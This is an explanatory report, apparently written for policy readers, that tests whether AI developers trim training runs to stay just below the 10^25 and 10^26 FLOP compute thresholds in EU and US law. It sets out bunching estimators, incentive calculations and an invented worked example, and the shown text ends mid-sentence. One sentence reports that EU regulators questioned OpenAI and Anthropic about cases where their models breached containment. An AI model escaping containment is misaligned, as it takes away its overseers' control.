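# Do AI developers keep training runs just below regulatory compute thresholds? Testing for bunching at 10^25 and 10^26 operations

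## What is bunching, and how would it reveal that developers avoid a compute threshold?

Several AI laws impose extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of computation to train, known as a compute threshold. The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 arithmetic operations, a one followed by 25 zeros. In the United States, officials have set it ten times higher, at 10^26. Developers can avoid the extra duties by training a slightly smaller model. When many people or firms respond to a legal limit in this way, an unusually large number of them end up just on the favourable side of it, which economists call bunching. Economists have looked for bunching at tax brackets and many other legal limits, and the same method could in principle show whether AI developers keep their training runs below the compute thresholds.

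A developer might plan a training run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Runs above 10^25 bring extra duties in the EU, including safety evaluations and the reporting of serious incidents, so the developer cuts the run by about a fifth, to 9.5 × 10^24, to avoid them. Outsiders couldn't tell that it had done this, because the finished model would resemble any other model of its size and the company could say it needed the chips for something else. But if ten developers did the same, a chart of published run sizes would have a cluster just below 10^25 and a gap just above it.

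### Counting the computation

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations a computer uses to adjust a model's internal values to fit its training data. This total is easily confused with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, illustrate the difference with Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that speed, 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 A100s one week. Real runs fall well short of full speed. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, assume 30 to 50% of it when they estimate costs. At 40%, the same run would take about 13,000 chips ten weeks.

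It is less obvious which operations belong in the total. Developers usually do one very large run, called pre-training, followed by smaller training runs, called fine-tuning. In Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act, part of the law's explanatory preamble, lawmakers counted everything that serves to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning added so little when they wrote. It usually added about 1%, and 14% in the largest case they knew of, leaving aside one small robotics model. Small additions still matter near a threshold, since adding 14% to the trimmed run of 9.5 × 10^24 operations brings the total to 1.08 × 10^25, back above 10^25.

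Run sizes also differ hugely. The dataset that Rahman and colleagues published in 2024 starts at 10^23 FLOP, and its largest models exceed 10^25, so it spans more than two orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The EU and US thresholds, 10^25 and 10^26, are one order of magnitude apart. On a linear axis from zero to 10^26, the EU threshold would sit a tenth of the way along, and nearly all the models would be squashed together at the left. Researchers therefore use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal multiples. This scale also suits the growth in training compute, which Heim and Koessler put at about four times a year since 2010, or an order of magnitude roughly every 20 months. On the logarithmic scale, the trim from 1.2 × 10^25 to 9.5 × 10^24 is a move of about a tenth of an order of magnitude.

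Lawmakers chose training compute as the trigger because it correlates with what a model can do and because developers can calculate it before release, or even before training starts. Lawmakers acknowledged in *Recital 111* that a model's full abilities may become clear only once people are using it, which is late to start requiring precautions.

A developer that learns early that its run will cross the threshold has time to shrink it. In *Recital 112*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lawmakers observed that training takes considerable planning and that developers allocate the compute upfront. They therefore required developers to notify regulators within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Heim and Koessler regard compute as hard to game because a smaller run generally produces a less capable, and so less risky, model. This is a good reason to doubt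 that developers make large cuts, but a weaker reason to doubt that they make small ones. A developer that trims its run by a fifth loses only a little capability and escapes the whole set of duties.

### Incomes under a tax line

Some British parents provide an example of bunching. Working parents in England can get government help with childcare, but a family loses both Tax-Free Childcare and its 30 funded hours a week once one parent's earnings pass an upper limit, according to CASE's *Childcare support could be substantially improved without substantial Government cost* (2026), a research summary from the London School of Economics. The limit is £100,000, so a parent on £99,500 who accepts a small rise can leave the family worse off. To avoid this, some parents turn down extra hours, and others pay more of their salary into a pension, which lowers the income that counts. Alencar (2026),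 in *Number of parents at edge of £100k tax trap to ‘grow dramatically’*, reported an estimate by the Centre for the Analysis of Taxation that nearly 12,000 parents could be keeping their income below the limit. Government data for 2022 put the number at about 1,100, but covered only parents of three- and four-year-olds, and the scheme has since expanded to younger children.

Researchers can detect bunching from the incomes alone. Incomes normally spread out smoothly, so slightly fewer people earn £101,000 than £99,000, but there is no natural reason for a sudden drop at exactly £100,000. If a chart of incomes has a spike at £99,900 and a dip at £100,500, the threshold is the likely cause. Researchers compare the chart with the smooth curve that would have existed without the threshold, which economists call the counterfactual distribution. They can't observe this curve, so they estimate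 it, usually from incomes further away on either side. Henrik Kleven's review *Bunching* (2016) describes how the method spread from the study of taxes to welfare programmes, education and regulation.

### Kinks and notches

Two different things happen to a British parent at £100,000, and economists expect them to leave different traces.

One kind of threshold is a kink, where the rate of a cost changes but its total does not jump. In the UK, the tax-free allowance shrinks as income rises above £100,000, which raises the effective income tax rate on each further pound from 40% to 60%. Someone who earns £101,000 therefore pays £200 more than they would if the rate had stayed at 40%.

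The loss of childcare support is a notch, a point where the total cost jumps. One pound of income over £100,000 loses the family all of the support. A government can turn a notch like this into a kink. The Week's *The UK's £100k tax trap* reports a think-tank proposal that would do so by replacing the sudden loss of support with a 3% tax on income over £100,000 for each child receiving it. A parent on £101,000 would then pay £30 per child.

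A compute threshold is a notch. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a model is presumed to belong to the more heavily regulated class when its training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP. The extra duties all apply at once above that point, rather than growing with the size of the run. The cutoff is a little less sharp than the childcare one, because the Commission may also place a smaller model in the class if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent. The trimmed run in the example therefore has a good chance of escaping the duties, but no guarantee.

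A little algebra helps to show which developers would bother. Write V(z) for what a run of z FLOP is worth to a developer once it has paid for the chips and the electricity, T for the threshold, and D for the cost of the extra duties. A developer whose preferred run z is larger than T can train it and comply, which leaves it with V(z) − D, or it can cut the run to the threshold and keep V(T). It cuts when

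V(z) − V(T) < D.

A developer planning a run just above the threshold T loses almost nothing by trimming it to T, so almost any D makes trimming worthwhile. The loss grows with the size of the planned run until, at some size H, it equals D. Developers that want runs larger than H train them and accept the duties. Every developer that wants a run between T and H cuts it to T, which leaves no runs between the two.

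Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, built a model of this kind for income taxpayers in Pakistan, where the tax on a person's whole income jumped at each bracket. In a zone just above each notch, a taxpayer could have both more money after tax and more free time by earning less. If everyone noticed this and could adjust, the zone would be empty. In practice it is only partly empty, because some people have not understood the rule or cannot easily change what they earn. Some AI developers would probably also stay just above a compute threshold, for example because they signed contracts for chips before anyone thought about it.

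### The two signs to look for

A notch should therefore produce excess mass just below the threshold and missing mass just above it. Excess mass is the number of cases beyond what the counterfactual distribution predicts, and missing mass is the shortfall relative to that prediction.

Suppose that without any law, developers would have trained 12 models using between 5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and 10 using between 10^25 and 2 × 10^25. Each range covers a doubling, so the two are equally wide on a logarithmic scale. With the law in force, a researcher counts 16 models in the lower range and 6 in the upper. The excess mass below the threshold and the missing mass above it are both 4, because four runs moved from the upper range to the lower one. If a developer also abandoned a run, or trained a model but never published it, the missing mass would exceed the excess mass.

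A pile of training runs just below a legal threshold, together with a hole just above it, is much harder to explain by other causes than either one alone. A pile alone could come from anything that makes one particular size attractive, including an ordinary kink. Kleven and Waseem note that a kink creates either a pile or a hole, never both, and that the incentive to bunch is much weaker than at a notch. A hole alone could mean only that few companies can afford runs above a certain size.

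### Why the test is harder for AI models

Kleven and Waseem had the records of every personal income tax filer in Pakistan for 2006 to 2008. Anyone running the same test on AI models has far less data and faces three main difficulties.

Bunching is hard to detect because there are so few models. Epoch AI, which keeps a public database of training compute, could identify only a few dozen above 10^25 FLOP in its 2025 list. Two or three models can therefore create or remove a clump, and chance alone will sometimes put three close together. This problem should ease as the number of models grows. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models the thresholds will capture by 2028, which helps regulators plan their oversight. A forecast based on past run sizes would be too high if developers then began keeping runs below the thresholds.

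The estimates are also imprecise. Many developers publish too little for outsiders to calculate training compute directly, so Epoch AI infers it from a model's scores on standard tests, a method that misses by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error of that size, a run of 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP could be listed as 4.3 × 10^24 or 2.1 × 10^25, while the trim in the example changed the run by a factor of less than 1.3. Errors like these spread out a cluster of models just below the threshold and fill in the gap just above it. Kleven and Waseem relied on official tax records because survey answers often contain too much error for bunching to be visible. Public compute estimates are closer to survey answers than to tax returns, so a smooth chart would be weak evidence that nobody is avoiding the threshold.

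Run sizes can also cluster for reasons unrelated to the law. Developers buy the same chips in similar quantities, work to similar budgets, aim for round numbers and match the size of a rival's last model. Larger runs are also rarer because they cost more. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at what they call an optimistic rental price, chip time costs about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and about $70 million for one of 10^26, and fewer companies can afford the larger run. If a group of mid-sized developers could all afford about 9 × 10^24 FLOP in the same year and nothing larger, their models would pile up below the EU threshold with a gap above it, even if the AI Act had no influence on their decisions.

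## What does a developer gain by staying below a threshold, and how else could it respond?

Whether a developer gains by staying below a threshold depends on how much the extra duties cost, which varies by law and by company. It also depends on the date, since developers have little reason to avoid a rule that nobody can yet enforce.

### The thresholds and their dates

Governments have written compute thresholds into at least six sets of rules, one of which is no longer in force.

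| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Announced | Duties apply from | Enforcement | Main duties above the threshold | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | December 2023 (political agreement) | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market | Fines possible from 2 August 2026 | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, secure it against attack | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
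| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 | 30 October 2023 | January 2024 | Rescinded 20 January 2025 | Report training runs and safety-test results to the federal government | None in the order |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Signed 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 | Publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents; larger companies also publish a safety framework | $1 million per violation |
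| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Signed December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Signed 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | Similar to California's, plus a yearly outside audit for larger companies | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
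| South Korea's AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 | September 2025 (draft decree) | 22 January 2026 | Fines possible from 22 January 2027 | Manage risks over the system's life and report on it | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

The EU, which has the lowest threshold, introduced its rules in stages. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, developers of new models have had to comply since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them for the first year. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission gained this power on 2 August 2026, together with powers to evaluate models and restrict access to them.

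If a model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes, unless the developer can show otherwise, that its capabilities match those of the most advanced models and that it therefore poses "systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer should estimate the total compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate is over the threshold, the two-week deadline for notifying the Commission can pass while the model is still training. A developer that stays below 10^25 avoids only the additional duties for models with systemic risk. It must still follow the rules on documentation and copyright for general-purpose models, a category that generally includes any model that was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, images or video.

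The Commission can raise the 10^25 threshold as technology advances, but it does not appear to have done so as of late November 2026. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarised an internal Commission note that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. By April, experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the following months. In July, the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the duties on some other AI systems, but the National Law Review notes that the timetable for general-purpose models did not change.

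Uncertainty about the future threshold could encourage developers to trim their training runs. A developer that stays below 10^25 operations today but expects to pass it next year only postpones the cost of setting up a compliance system. It may avoid this cost altogether if the Commission raises the threshold before then.

In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which companies had to tell the federal government about their training runs and safety tests. This duty was light compared with the EU's, and the order carried no fine of its own, so a developer had little to gain from staying below the threshold. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and nothing replaced it until California's law took effect a year later.

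California, New York and Illinois have closely similar laws, all of which define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Skadden's briefing *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Skadden adds that New York also requires the compute to have cost more than $100 million, but it may be describing the bill that legislators first passed in 2025, which contained this condition and was later amended. If the condition still applies, a cheap run could exceed 10^26 operations without triggering New York's duties. At the optimistic rental price that Heim and Koessler used, spending reaches $100 million only at about 1.4 × 10^26 operations.

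Illinois requires a yearly audit by an independent firm, a duty that Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as having no equivalent in California or New York. The audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The gain from staying below 10^26 will therefore grow at the start of 2028, at least for companies that need an audit.

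Sources disagree about whether South Korea's threshold is in force. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) describes a draft decree from the science ministry that applied safety duties to systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP. Yoo's *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (2025) reported that the ministry would finalise the decree largely as drafted. However, *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's regulation database, records that the signed version left out the drafted safety provisions. AlgeriaTech's *What the Law Actually Says*, the source for the fines in the table, still treats 10^26 as the dividing line. The threshold probably survived, since the ministry had announced no major changes a month before the signing. Even if it did, a maximum fine of about $20,000 gives a developer little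 reason to redesign a training run, although Korean officials can also order a company to suspend a service that they consider a safety threat.

### The revenue test

In the three US states, the heaviest duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the Illinois law, like California's, as having two tiers, with some duties for anyone who trains a frontier model and greater ones for developers with revenue above $500 million.

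A start-up with revenue of $50 million could train a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and still be exempt from California's safety framework requirement and the Illinois audit. It would have to publish some information about the model and report serious incidents, but a small team could do both, so it would gain very little by cutting the run to 10^26 FLOP. Companies with revenue above $500 million face all the duties, but they are few, and most that train large models can afford to comply.

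The EU's 10^25 threshold has no revenue test. A small European company that trains its first model above it has the same kinds of duties as Google, so smaller firms have much more reason to avoid the EU threshold than the American thresholds.

### When trimming pays

A developer trims, as before, when V(z) − V(T) < D, the cost of the extra duties. A formula for V, a run's value after paying for compute, makes it possible to put numbers on this. The one below is this report's own illustration, not an estimate from the literature:

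V(z) = a ln z − pz

Here p is the price of one operation and a measures how much the developer values scale. The natural logarithm, ln, rises by the same amount each time z doubles, so going from 10^25 to 2 × 10^25 operations adds as much value as going from 2 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^25. This fits the common observation that developers must multiply their compute to get steady improvements.

Without any law, the developer would keep adding operations until one more was worth what it cost, which happens at z = a/p. Its planned spending on compute, pz, then equals a.

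Now suppose that the planned run is x times the threshold. By cutting it to the threshold, the developer loses a ln x in value and saves a − a/x in spending. Its net loss is a(ln x − 1 + 1/x). Since a is also the planned spending, the developer trims when

D / planned spending > ln x − 1 + 1/x.

The next table applies this to the EU threshold, assuming compute costs $16 million per 10^25 FLOP, a little over twice Heim and Koessler's optimistic price. The break-even cost is the value of D at which the developer is indifferent between trimming and complying.

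| Planned run (FLOP) | Planned spending | Break-even cost as a share of spending | Break-even cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × 10^25 | $17.6 million | 0.4% | $0.08 million |
| 1.2 × 10^25 | $19.2 million | 1.6% | $0.3 million |
| 1.5 × 10^25 | $24 million | 7.2% | $1.7 million |
| 2 × 10^25 | $32 million | 19% | $6.2 million |
| 3 × 10^25 | $48 million | 43% | $21 million |
| 10^26 | $160 million | 140% | $224 million |

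A developer planning a run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations would trim it below 10^25 to avoid duties costing $300,000, while one planning 3 × 10^25 would do so only if the duties cost more than $21 million. This break-even cost rises steeply with the size of the planned run because the last operations are worth barely more than they cost, so the developer loses little by giving them up. Deeper cuts remove operations it values much more. At Heim and Koessler's price, the break-even cost for a run of 1.5 × 10^25 falls from $1.7 million to about $0.8 million.

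A run at 10^26 operations costs ten times as much as one at 10^25, so the break-even cost for the same percentage overshoot is also ten times higher. If the duties cost $1.7 million, a developer would have reason to trim a run planned at up to 1.5 × 10^25 operations in the EU, but only up to about 1.15 × 10^26 under the American laws.

The break-even calculation understates how hard it is to trim a training run. The Commission treats all later training by the same developer as part of the same model, and a developer below the threshold must keep monitoring its total for as long as the model is in use. A developer that plans to keep improving its model would therefore have to leave room for later training. If it cut its main run from 1.5 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^24 operations, the break-even cost would rise from $1.7 million to $3.9 million. Runs by such developers would also be spread out below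 the threshold rather than bunched just under it.

The Commission could also place the trimmed model in the systemic-risk class anyway. A developer that puts the chance of this at one in four would expect trimming to avoid only three-quarters of the cost of the duties. Trimming would then be worthwhile only if the duties cost more than $2.3 million, rather than $1.7 million.

The formula also assumes that a developer's loss grows smoothly as its model gets smaller, but customers may simply choose whichever model is best. A company that falls from first place to second because it cut its training run by a third could lose far more than the formula implies, while a company far from first place might lose less.

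### What the duties might cost

The cost of the duties, D, is the least certain number in this calculation. The nearest official estimate is for high-risk systems, such as software for hiring staff or deciding who gets a loan. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, or roughly 4%. The duties for large general-purpose models are different, so the percentage may not apply to them.

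Above 10^25 operations, developers must test the model for dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks they find for as long as the model is on the market. They also need adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The $1.7 million in the example would pay for five or six specialists for a year, if each costs $300,000 in salary and overheads. A company with no safety staff would probably need at least that many people for more than a year. Newcomers may therefore plausibly face costs high enough to justify trimming a run planned at 1.5 × 10^25 operations, though nobody outside these companies can verify this.

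Compliance costs jump more at 10^25 for developers that release their models under a free and open-source licence. These developers are exempt from some of the EU's documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk, so when they cross the threshold they take on those duties as well as the extra ones for systemic-risk models. They may also find it harder to keep reducing risks after release, because users can run their own copies.

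Crossing a threshold also brings attention from regulators, a burden that is hard to value in money. In autumn 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which their models had breached containment, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies also had to explain what they had since changed in their risk assessments and security practices. A small developer might well want to avoid such inquiries, even if it could easily pay for the testing.

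### Who has a reason to trim

Most of the best-known AI companies would gain almost nothing by staying below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The largest training runs now exceed 10^26 FLOP, so a company planning one would have to shrink it by a factor of ten to escape the EU's duties. In the model, this is worthwhile only if complying would cost more than 140% of planned spending, or $224 million. No plausible set of duties costs this much.

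Companies that already have one model above the threshold also gain less by keeping the next one below it. They have already hired the staff and built the procedures, and the Commission accepts that developers may be able to design some safety measures once and apply them to all their models. The American laws reduce the gain further because they attach many duties to the company rather than the model. A company becomes a frontier developer by training a single frontier model, so it could keep its second model below the threshold and still have most of the same duties.

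The EU rules probably also weaken the incentive to stay below 10^26. A company that sells in Europe and approaches 10^26 has usually been complying with the EU's duties since its models passed 10^25. The state laws cover much of the same ground, including plans for managing severe risks and reports of serious incidents, so they add little burden. Any bunching is therefore more likely at 10^25.

That leaves a fairly narrow group with a real reason to trim a training run. These companies sell in the EU, have no model above 10^25 operations and are planning their first run above it, at up to twice that size. Developers of open models have the strongest motive among them.

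Companies may not stay in this group for long. If a developer's runs grow fourfold a year, the rate Heim and Koessler give for the whole field, its planned runs would grow from 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^25 operations in about three and a half months. A developer that trims a run of 1.2 × 10^25 today would be planning one of 4.8 × 10^25 a year later, and staying below the threshold would then cost it about $60 million at the same prices. Trimming would therefore delay a fast-growing company's crossing by perhaps one model. Slower-growing companies could stay just below the threshold for years, so they are more likely to produce a visible cluster.

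### The dispute over tailoring

Critics of fixed thresholds, including the Oxford legal scholar Sandra Wachter and the computer scientist Sara Hooker, expect developers to tailor their models to stay below them. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Hooker also questions whether training compute is a good guide to risk. She argues that the relationship between the two is uncertain and keeps changing, and would prefer thresholds that change as models develop.

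Heim and Koessler defend thresholds partly on the ground that a smaller run makes a less capable model. They think regulators should use compute as a first filter to choose which models to examine more closely, and not as the sole basis for deciding which precautions a developer must take. A few models trained just below the threshold do limited damage to such a filter if regulators have other ways of finding them, such as the Commission's power to designate smaller models.

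On the calculation above, a developer planning a training run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations could easily be tempted to cut it to just below 10^25. The harm is that regulators would have no automatic right to see safety tests of a model that is practically the same as the one the developer planned.

Critics can add that algorithms keep improving, so a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP in 2026 is more capable than one trained with the same compute in 2023. This weakens the threshold as a measure of risk. It does not necessarily make trimming more attractive, because better algorithms help larger runs too. In the model, an algorithm that doubles the value of every operation adds a ln 2 to the value of both the planned run and the trimmed one, so the gap between them stays the same.

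Developers plan training runs months ahead, so they would find it harder to tailor a run to a threshold that might move. That uncertainty would also affect honest developers. Bertuzzi describes the EU's decision as a test of how well adaptable rules can be combined with legal predictability.

### Responses that leave no cluster

Developers can respond to a threshold in ways other than trimming a training run, and some of these change what companies do without changing the distribution of run sizes.

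The simplest response is to comply. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which companies can use to show that they meet the rules. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign at all. Developers that comply train the runs they would have trained anyway, so a chart of run sizes would look the same as it would without the law. A lack of bunching just below the threshold could therefore mean that the law is working as intended.

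Developers can also cross the threshold and contest the classification. They have to show, for example with benchmark results, that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission considers how far the model exceeds 10^25, and the standard rises as the best models improve. A developer with a model of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP therefore has a better argument now that the largest runs exceed 10^26. The Commission does not grant exemptions on the grounds that safety measures have removed the risk.

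The duties continue until the Commission informs the developer that it has accepted the arguments. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. In a chart of run sizes, a model whose developer won a challenge would look the same as one whose developer complied, because both would be above the threshold. The list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 of the Act requires the Commission to publish could distinguish them, since it would omit the successfully challenged model. If challenges are easy to win, developers will also have less reason to trim training runs to stay below the threshold.

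A third option is to keep the model out of the EU. The EU's duties apply to any company that makes a model available on the EU market, wherever it is based. In July 2024 Meta told the news site Axios that it would not release its next multimodal model, which handles both images and text, in the EU because regulation there was too unpredictable. Its main concern was reportedly data protection law rather than the AI Act, but the case shows that a large company will sometimes withhold a model from the EU. This option makes most sense for developers with few European customers. They would keep their planned run size, so their models would appear above the threshold in any worldwide database. A researcher could test for this response by checking whether models just above 10^25 are missing from the EU more often than models just below it.

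Withholding a model is much less practical under the American laws. Crowell & Moring point out that the laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in California, New York or Illinois, and few large developers could give up those three states.

Some developers could have changed a model's release date instead of the size of its training run. Models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so a company with a nearly finished model had a reason to release it before the first date. This would produce a cluster of release dates rather than run sizes, which would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary busy month because competitors often release models within weeks of each other.

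Developers might also shift effort to stages of development that a law counts differently or not at all. For instance, the computation a model uses to answer users' questions is not training. The EU limits this response by counting a wide range of activities before release, but each jurisdiction has to draw its own boundary somewhere. Such a shift would leave a model below the threshold, perhaps well below it, so models might not bunch just under 10^25. Instead, a model might perform better than others with similar training compute. Better data or algorithms would have the same effect, however, so this evidence would be weak without information from inside the company.

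Finally, a developer that crosses the threshold can publish less about how it trained the model. In the EU it would still have to give the Commission its estimate of training compute, to two significant figures, but the submission system is confidential, so the public would not see the figure. If developers just above 10^25 disclosed less than those just below it, the chart would show a gap above the threshold even though nobody had made a run smaller.

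## How do economists measure bunching?

Economists first estimated the counterfactual distribution at tax kinks and later extended the method to notches, the category that includes the compute thresholds.

### From kinks to notches

In *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, Saez (2010) looked for clusters of American taxpayers at the incomes where the tax rate on an extra dollar changes. He wanted to estimate the elasticity of taxable income, which is the percentage by which reported income rises when the share people keep of each extra dollar rises by 1%. Governments need this figure to predict how much money a tax change will raise.

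Take an invented tax that rises from 20% to 30% on each dollar above $50,000. Some people who would have earned slightly more than $50,000 now find that the extra work isn't worth it, and they stop at $50,000. The furthest of them would have earned $50,000 plus some amount Δz. If h people per dollar would have had incomes in this range without the higher rate, the number of people in the pile, B, is roughly

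B = h × Δz.

Suppose the pile contains 2,000 extra people and h is 2 per dollar. Then Δz is $1,000, or 2% of income. People now keep 70 cents of each extra dollar instead of 80, a drop of 12.5%, so the elasticity is 2% divided by 12.5%, or 0.16.

Saez found clear bunching in tax data at the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a US payment to low earners, but only among the self-employed. A simple model of tax evasion could explain it, so these people may have changed the income they reported rather than how much they worked. Public figures for training compute have the same ambiguity, because a developer that publishes its own total could understate it instead of shrinking the run.

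Saez estimated h by measuring the density of incomes on each side of the cluster and, in effect, joining the two with a straight line. In 2011 Raj Chetty and three co-authors replaced the line with a polynomial, a flexible curve fitted to the whole distribution outside the cluster. Kleven and Waseem then adapted the polynomial to notches, where a researcher can measure a gap in the distribution as well as a cluster.

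### The estimator step by step

The researcher sorts the cases into bins of equal width and counts how many fall into each. Kleven and Waseem used bins of 100 rupees, or about a dollar. For training runs, the bins should be equally wide on a logarithmic scale, with one bin edge exactly on the threshold so that no bin contains runs from both sides.

Next the researcher chooses a window around the threshold z*, from a lower edge z_L to an upper edge z_U, and fits this equation to the counts:

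cⱼ = β₀ + β₁zⱼ + β₂zⱼ² + … + βₚzⱼᵖ + γⱼ + error

Here cⱼ is the number of cases in bin j, zⱼ is the bin's position, and p is the degree of the polynomial, which limits how many times the curve can bend. Each bin inside the window has its own constant γⱼ, and γⱼ is zero for all other bins. These constants let the equation match the counts inside the window exactly, so only the bins outside it affect the shape of the curve.

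The researcher then drops the constants and extends the curve across the window. This gives the counterfactual count for each bin:

ĉⱼ = β̂₀ + β̂₁zⱼ + β̂₂zⱼ² + … + β̂ₚzⱼᵖ

Subtracting one set of counts from the other gives the two quantities of interest:

B = sum of (cⱼ − ĉⱼ) over the bins from z_L up to z*

M = sum of (ĉⱼ − cⱼ) over the bins from z* up to z_U

B is the excess mass and M is the missing mass.

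The result depends on where the window begins and ends. Researchers usually set the lower edge by eye, at the point where the counts start to rise above their trend. Alosa (2025), in the lecture slides *Bunching Techniques to Identify Threshold Effects*, sets the upper edge, z_U, so that B equals M, because if the only response to the threshold is to move below it, every case in the pile must have come from the hole. In the 2012 draft of their paper, Kleven and Waseem instead chose both edges by judgment and checked whether other choices changed the results.

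Choosing the degree of the polynomial also takes judgment, and Alosa recommends trying several. Kleven and Waseem could use a ninth-degree polynomial because they had about a million tax returns a year. A curve that flexible would bend around every chance clump in data on a few dozen AI models. A straight line or a gentle curve is probably the most complex fit that AI data can support.

To measure the uncertainty in their bunching estimate, they drew at random from the gaps between the fitted curve and the actual counts to create many artificial datasets, then estimated bunching again on each. The standard error is the standard deviation of those estimates.

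### A worked example

The counts below are invented. They describe 114 models, 31 of them above 10^25 FLOP, in bins one-tenth of an order of magnitude wide, so each bin starts at about 1.26 times the compute of the one before. The last column shows the counterfactual count given by a straight line, the simplest polynomial.

| Size of run (log₁₀ FLOP) | Size of run (10^24 FLOP) | Models counted | Models expected without the threshold |
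|---|---|---|---|
| 24.4–24.5 | 2.5–3.2 | 15 | 15 |
| 24.5–24.6 | 3.2–4.0 | 14 | 14 |
| 24.6–24.7 | 4.0–5.0 | 13 | 13 |
| 24.7–24.8 | 5.0–6.3 | 12 | 12 |
| 24.8–24.9 | 6.3–7.9 | 11 | 11 |
| 24.9–25.0 | 7.9–10 | 18 | 10 |
| 25.0–25.1 | 10–12.6 | 4 | 9 |
| 25.1–25.2 | 12.6–15.8 | 6 | 8 |
| 25.2–25.3 | 15.8–20 | 6 | 7 |
| 25.3–25.4 | 20–25 | 6 | 6 |
| 25.4–25.5 | 25–32 | 5 | 5 |
| 25.5–25.6 | 32–40 | 4 | 4 |

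The pile is clearly in the bin just below the threshold, so the researcher sets the lower edge of the window at 24.9. The upper edge is harder to see, so the researcher starts with a narrow window and widens it one bin at a time, refitting the line at each step.

| Upper edge of window | Excess mass | Missing mass |
|---|---|---|
| 25.1 | 8.3 | 4.7 |
| 25.2 | 8.1 | 6.7 |
| 25.3 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

If the window's upper edge is at 25.1, the depleted bins at 25.1–25.2 and 25.2–25.3 pull the fitted line down, and the hole looks too small to account for the pile. The hole and the pile match in size once the window extends to 25.3, or 2 × 10^25 FLOP. By this estimate, eight of the 24 developers that would have trained runs between 10^25 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP trimmed them.

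Economists often divide the excess mass by the average expected count in the window's bins below the threshold. Here that gives 8/10, or 0.8. Kleven and Waseem report ratios of 16 to 44 for self-employed Pakistanis, but their bins were so narrow that those ratios aren't comparable to this one.

Real counts would not fall on a straight line, and the matching rule can also go wrong when developers respond in other ways. Suppose the four developers in the 25.0–25.1 bin had kept their compute secret, leaving that bin empty. The missing mass would then be 8.7 at the first step, already more than the excess mass of 8.3, so the researcher would stop there and conclude that nobody had trimmed a run larger than 1.26 × 10^25. When the threshold drives some observations out of the upper range altogether, as it does here, Alosa suggests fitting the curve only to bins below the threshold. That avoids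 the contaminated bins, but the researcher must then extend the curve much further beyond the data.

### The region nobody should choose

Researchers can use the zone just above a tax notch, where people would be better off earning less, to measure how many did not respond. Suppose that people pay 10% of their income in tax if they earn up to 100,000 rupees, and 12% of their whole income if they earn more. Someone who earns 100,000 keeps 90,000. Someone who earns 101,000 works more and keeps only 88,880. The disadvantage lasts until income reaches about 102,273, where the person again keeps 90,000. With t for the lower tax rate and Δt for the increase, the width of the range is

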